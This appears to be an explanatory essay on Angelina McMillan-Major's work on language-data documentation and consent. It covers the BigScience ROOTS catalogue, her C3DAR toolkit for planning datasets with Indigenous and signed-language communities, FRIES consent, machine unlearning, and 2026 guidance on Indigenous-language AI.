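"Stochastic Parrots" advises collecting no more data than a team can document. BigScience, which had one of that paper's authors working on its data, instead based the amount of text it collected on the size of its model. The ROOTS team acknowledge that this conflicts with their own values of consent and privacy, since it is nearly impossible to identify everyone whose writing is in a web crawl and ask them. They add that some of the catalogued datasets raise the same concern, including WuDao, which consists of web text and provides much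 of the Chinese text.

The team filtered the crawl with help from speakers of its 13 languages. McMillan-Major's listed contribution to ROOTS was to gather closed-class words for many languages. These are grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "and" in English, that appear in almost all ordinary sentences. A page with very few of them is probably a list of search keywords, so the software discarded it. Together, the filters removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones.

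BigScience trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on ROOTS and released the model in 2022. McMillan-Major is one of several hundred co-authors on the BLOOM paper. Newer models have since overtaken BLOOM, but its data is still unusually open to inspection. The ROOTS team published cards for the individual parts of the corpus and released a large portion of the text to people who accept the project's ethical charter.

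### Whether documenting first made the data more representative

McMillan-Major and colleagues conclude that documenting data during collection can help make a dataset more representative. The best evidence is the range of places covered within each language. The catalogue has more Spanish entries from Latin America and the Caribbean (15) than from Europe (11), and its English entries include ten from Asia, six from Africa and five from Oceania. Because volunteers recorded locations as they went, the organisers could see which regions were missing while they could still look for more entries.

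A varied list of sources does not guarantee a varied corpus. Niger-Congo languages appear in 29 of the 192 entries, about 15%, but 13 of those entries are organisations, which may hold useful material but are not themselves downloadable text. In ROOTS, all the African languages apart from Arabic make up about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.03% of the total, while English has more than a thousand times as much text. The web crawl widened the gap because it added no text in any Niger-Congo language.

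The catalogue has other gaps, which the paper acknowledges. It includes no signed languages and omits some of the world's most widely spoken languages. Most entries are written text from the internet or book archives, and none come from private settings such as medical appointments. Volunteers did not record the age, class or other characteristics of the people who produced the language. The paper assumes that the catalogue represents such groups unevenly, but nobody can check this from the entries.

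It is also hard to tell how much documentation contributed. BigScience did two new things at once, describing sources before collecting them and inviting speakers of the languages to suggest them. The speakers' local knowledge could explain most of the geographical range, and they might have found the same newspapers and archives without filling in a long form. Nobody built a comparable corpus with the same volunteers and no catalogue, so documentation's contribution remains plausible but untested.

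The case for documenting sources first is stronger when it comes to rights. Developers who know a source's custodian and licence can ask for permission or leave the source out before training a model on its text, which they cannot easily remove afterwards. But the catalogue had no system for enforcing such decisions, and it displayed entries that volunteers had marked as breaking the licence of their original source. Only two entries had a community as custodian, compared with 45 for universities and research institutions and 41 for companies. Permission from a university or company does not show that the people who wrote or spoke the material agreed to its use.

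## The C3DAR toolkit and consent in language data

The BigScience catalogue recorded who held each source, but hardly any of the holders were language communities. In her 2023 dissertation, McMillan-Major asked how documentation could meet the needs of more people than the researchers and engineers who usually write and read it, and how it could support joint projects between researchers and language communities. She concentrated on Indigenous communities and on deaf communities that use signed languages. Researchers from outside these communities have long studied them on the researchers' own terms. Linguists, for example, have recorded a language and then claimed ownership of the material through the copyright in their publications.

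McMillan-Major is hearing and has Chippewa-Cree and white European ancestry. She writes that she does not presume to represent any of these communities. She started from rules that communities had already published.

### What communities ask of researchers

The two earlier comparisons that McMillan-Major built on covered only spoken languages and only ethical guidelines, which describe how researchers should behave towards a community. She added signed languages, as well as licences, which specify what people may do with a particular dataset.

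She looked through more than 400 documents and kept 71 as candidates. For each of six world regions, she wanted five documents in English, four from communities and one from a research or government body. Each set needed at least one guideline, one licence and one document about a signed language, and she chose at random within those rules. She had no guideline for Asia and no suitable signed-language document for North or South America, so she filled the three gaps with international guidelines on signed languages. She also included the policies of five language archives, for a total of 35 documents. One of the documents was the licence for the German Sign Language corpus in Hamburg.

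McMillan-Major then labelled every sentence with the value it expressed. She adapted the labels from the code of ethics of the International Society of Ethnobiology, a field that studies how peoples know and use the living things around them. The society had developed the code with Indigenous groups. After a trial on 15 documents, she revised the wording and added two labels, "ownership and permission" and "diversity and representation". The final set had 20 values, plus "none" for text such as headings and background. She labelled 38.8% of the 3,355 sentences "none".

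| Documents | Most frequent value | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | Supporting community research | 5.9% |
| Africa | Diligence | 8.5% |
| Asia | Acknowledgement and due credit | 11.6% |
| Europe | Prior rights and responsibilities | 6.1% |
| North America | Supporting community research | 12.7% |
| Oceania | Reciprocity, mutual benefit and equitable sharing | 7.8% |
| South America | Prior rights and responsibilities | 9.2% |
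| Signed languages | Diligence | 12.1% |

"Supporting community research" means helping a community investigate its own questions by its own methods. "Prior rights" are the rights a community already holds over its land, resources and knowledge. "Diligence" is the preparation an outsider should do before starting, which in the signed-language documents mostly meant learning to sign. The regional differences are suggestive at best, because each region has only four or five documents and a long guideline contributes far more sentences than a short licence.

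The labels are also not very reliable. Bender independently labelled four of the documents, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Without the "none" category, kappa fell to 0.31. Agreement was low on the most frequent values. In those four documents, McMillan-Major marked 56 sentences as "supporting community research", and Bender gave only 10 of them the same label. Bender never used "prior rights and responsibilities", the second most frequent value overall, and the two agreed only once on "reciprocity", the third. McMillan-Major's explanation is that the society wrote its principles to reinforce one another, whereas labels have to be mutually exclusive.

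So the ranking is weak evidence of what communities care about most. The requests in the documents are much firmer evidence, and McMillan-Major mainly used them when she designed C3DAR. The San of southern Africa want researchers to be open about their funding, their purpose and any change of plan. The Khoikhoi describe consent as a process in which people discuss a proposal in their own language, with enough time and without intimidation. The Coeur d'Alene Tribe in Idaho points out that co-authorship can be the wrong reward where a community disapproves of one person standing out. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, forbids using its transcription tool to build Māori datasets or language models, so that control over the technology stays with Māori.

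The archives' own policies were a poor match for this. McMillan-Major found no sentences in them that she could label as being about collaboration.

### Planning a dataset together

McMillan-Major released C3DAR (pronounced "cedar") in August 2023, under terms that let anyone reuse it freely. *Collaborative Discussions for the Documentation and Design of Linguistic Archival Resources (C3DAR)* (McMillan-Major, 2023) describes a team filling in the schema "with a future dataset in mind" and revising it as the project develops. The team produces a plan and a first draft of the documentation together.

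She built it from Version 2 of data statements, whose instructions she put into the future tense. She then took most of the questions about distribution and maintenance from datasheets. The Version 2 team had left these out because they concern what will happen to a dataset, not what it contains. As two new elements, they raised the total from 15 to 17:

- header, executive summary, curation rationale and source datasets;
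- language varieties, language users, annotators and linguistic situation;
- preprocessing, capture quality, limitations and metadata;
- ethical review, distribution, maintenance, other and glossary.

Finally, she applied what she had learned from the guidelines and licences. She dropped "speaker" and "speech" as general terms because they imply that spoken language is the norm, and she added decisions for the community to make or help make.

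| Element | What the team has to settle before collecting data |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | How the dataset will support the community's goals |
| Language users | Which demographic categories the community itself uses, and which details are safe to publish |
| Preprocessing | How to protect people on video, since blurring a signer's face can remove part of the language |
| Distribution | Which parts anyone may see, which only some groups may see, and which stay within the community; whether to allow research, commercial or courtroom use |
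| Maintenance | Who will look after the data, and how someone can have a recording removed |
| Glossary | Which of the community's own terms readers will need explained |

Much of what the guidelines ask for concerns how people treat each other and did not fit into any element, so McMillan-Major wrote 12 best practices for collaboration, separate from 15 on writing the documentation. At least one researcher should know the community's language, because relying on interpreters can change the results. The community should help set the goals, the methods and the standards for judging success, and should decide whether consent is individual or collective. It should keep ownership of its knowledge and data, and receive copies of whatever the project produces. The partners should discuss early who will benefit, whether anyone may sell products based on the data, and how long each side's approval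 procedures take. They should also agree in advance on a way to mediate disputes.

### The archive scenario

The dissertation contains three invented scenarios of C3DAR in use. In one, an Indigenous community in the United States wants teaching materials and contacts a university archive that holds documents in the community's language. Nobody has digitised or translated them. The archivist suggests planning the work with C3DAR and assumes that the results will go online under an open licence, as in many earlier projects.

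When the two sides reach the distribution element, the community's representatives reject unrestricted access because some of the material is for members only. Nothing is online yet, so the archivist can still design a system with restricted access, and the two sides work out how members will get in. Community members draft the translations, and an elder helps edit them. The community later negotiates the return of the original documents and, in exchange, lets researchers it approves use the unrestricted part of the digital collection.

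The decision about access would have come up anyway, but probably after the archivist had published the files. By then, people might already have copied them, and a data statement could only have recorded the mistake.

Planning can also lead to a decision not to collect data. In another scenario, a deaf developer and a linguist want recordings of American Sign Language for a kitchen assistant. They conclude that the privacy risk to the signers is too great and instead design an app that each user trains at home on their own signing. McMillan-Major adds that she is hearing and had not asked deaf people whether they would want such a product.

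These stories explain what the toolkit is for, but they cannot show that it works, since their author chose how they end. In the one story that ends in failure, a university makes C3DAR compulsory for ethics approval and automates the form. Once approved, a researcher wants to start collecting data immediately, while the community wants several more weeks to discuss what it will get out of the research. Neither side knew this about the other because they had completed the automated form without talking to each other, and the project collapses.

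### Limits, and the trial that did not take place

McMillan-Major proposed a trial in which researchers who belong to the communities they study would plan a real or hypothetical dataset with C3DAR. She would interview them before they began, partway through and at the end. She did not carry out the trial for the dissertation, but held preliminary conversations with five researchers instead. Two worked on signed languages (American, British and Israeli), one on Eastern Cherokee, and two on Argentinian Spanish and Turkish, which are not minority languages in their own countries. They generally thought the toolkit would be useful, though none had used it. One feared that it would become another form to complete before research could start.

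She acknowledges other weaknesses. She read only public documents in English, so she missed rules that communities keep to themselves, pass on orally or publish in other languages. C3DAR is a long written text, which is awkward for people who sign or whose language has no standard writing system. Researchers don't have to follow it, and they could cite its best practices to win a community's agreement and then ignore them. She also notes the irony that, for lack of time, she developed a toolkit for collaboration largely alone.

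C3DAR's most visible later use is in data statements. In Version 3, published in 2024, McMillan-Major and Bender adopted C3DAR's 17 elements and worded the questions to suit datasets being planned as well as finished ones. The Hamburg team's update to this version is some evidence that the new headings are workable, but their corpus already existed, so the update does not test whether C3DAR helps a community and researchers plan one.

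### What Version 3 added and left out

The advice on licences grew considerably, as some of the five researchers had asked. If a dataset has access restrictions to keep out scrapers (programs that copy material from websites in bulk), its licence should require anyone hosting a copy to impose the same restrictions. McMillan-Major and Bender also point to licences that teams can adapt, including Te Hiku Media's and the Hamburg one. They recommend having a procedure for receiving and judging requests to remove data, and designing it with the people in the dataset. Those people now include anyone the text is about, as well as those who produced it.

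Because Version 3 is for language datasets of every kind, it gives communities less authority than C3DAR does. Under C3DAR, the community should decide whether outsiders may use the data for research or profit, whereas under Version 3 the creators should "engage stakeholders" in that decision. Version 3 also omits the 12 best practices for collaboration and the question about the community's goals. McMillan-Major and Bender refer projects that communities lead or help to design back to C3DAR, but a team will look for its stronger terms only if it regards its project as one of these.

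### Consent in the 2024 interview

When Society + Technology at UW interviewed McMillan-Major in 2024, she was reluctant to let them put the audio online. She explained that a voice identifies its owner, and that automated crawlers could collect the recording and feed it into a model. Developers can use how a person sounds and which words they choose, whatever the topic. She worried less about AI making people stupider than about people getting used to giving up rights over such data in exchange for convenience, which concentrates power in a few big companies.

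Her standard for consent is FRIES: freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. It comes from writing about bodily consent. Applied to data, it means that people agree to a particular use without pressure, know what they are agreeing to, actually want it, and can change their minds. Opt-out consent doesn't meet this standard, because people may not know they can opt out, and neither does clicking "accept" on unread terms.

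McMillan-Major contrasts this with good practice in language archives. A researcher who wants to use an old recording goes to the family of the person who made it and explains what the research is for, what others will see and what the community will get in return. The researcher is responsible for making sure the family understands.

FRIES is easiest to apply to one person at a time, whereas C3DAR allows for collective consent. Individual and collective consent can conflict. A family may want to withdraw a recording that the wider community relies on for teaching, or a community may want to restrict a story that the storyteller was happy to share. In her dissertation, McMillan-Major says that a removal procedure has to establish who has the authority to request removal, but she leaves that decision to each project.

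### Taking data out of a trained model

Reversibility is the part of FRIES that McMillan-Major thinks has no technical equivalent yet. An archive can delete a recording, but a model trained on it contains no separate copy to delete. Training made small changes to a vast number of weights, and each later example changed the same weights again, so deleting the file does not undo its effect on the model. She said that people were trying to remove parts of models, but she was "not convinced" because she did not know how it could work even in theory. She accepted that one can always remove the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures.

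A developer can also retrain from scratch without the disputed data. This removes the data's influence completely, but retraining a large language model is very expensive, and the developer would possibly be doing it for one person's request. "Machine Unlearning" (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a cheaper version. The developer divides the training data into portions, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. Removing part of the data is therefore possible in principle, if the developer planned for it. But each model learns from less data, which makes the method unattractive for large language models.

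Most work on existing language models only approximates removal, by training the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted material. It is hard to tell whether this removes the information or only suppresses it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods of this kind that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the treated models kept 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. When they stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. This supports McMillan-Major's doubts about the models then in use.

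Her objection is weaker for the small systems a language community might build for itself. The owners of a speech recogniser trained on 20 hours of recordings can realistically retrain it after removing one recording. A community can also keep texts in a database that a model searches during use, and delete an entry whenever someone asks. Neither option helps once outsiders have downloaded the recordings or the model.

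### Guidance from 2026

Some companies now use communities' language data without asking them. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation in British Columbia that supports First Nations languages, and the nonprofit Endangered Languages Project address this in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, written with Aidan Pine and last revised in June 2026. Their main example is Meta, which built text-to-speech models for four Indigenous languages of Canada using recordings scraped from a religious audio publisher, apparently against the publisher's terms. Meta released the models without the speakers' knowledge or permission.

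The guidance is consistent with McMillan-Major's views on most points. It calls for continuing consent throughout a project and protection against scraping, and it opposes the open release of data unless a community language authority clearly agrees. One contributor, Keoni Mahelona, is from Te Hiku Media, whose licence McMillan-Major had studied. The guidance also treats the voice as especially sensitive, as she does, and reports that communities fear imitations of their members, especially those who have died.

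Under C3DAR, a community owns its knowledge and data, but the partners negotiate who owns anything else the project produces. Pine and the two organisations go further and want community collaborators to own the models outright as well, and to control any synthetic speech. This closes a gap, because a company that returns the recordings but keeps the model still has most of what it wanted from the recordings.

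The authors are also warier of the technology. They advise communities not to rush into partnerships, and warn that companies may demonstrate a tool in English when, as far as they know, almost no AI technology works as well in any Indigenous language. C3DAR starts once a community and a researcher have agreed to work together. Before then, the 2026 guidance's ten questions for technology companies are more useful. They cover where the training data came from, who checks the model's quality, and how the company knows that the speakers it consults have a mandate from their community.

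The guidance offers no way to remove a voice from a trained model. It instead recommends that developers obtain consent again before they deploy or distribute a model, while a community that has changed its mind can still stop it from spreading.
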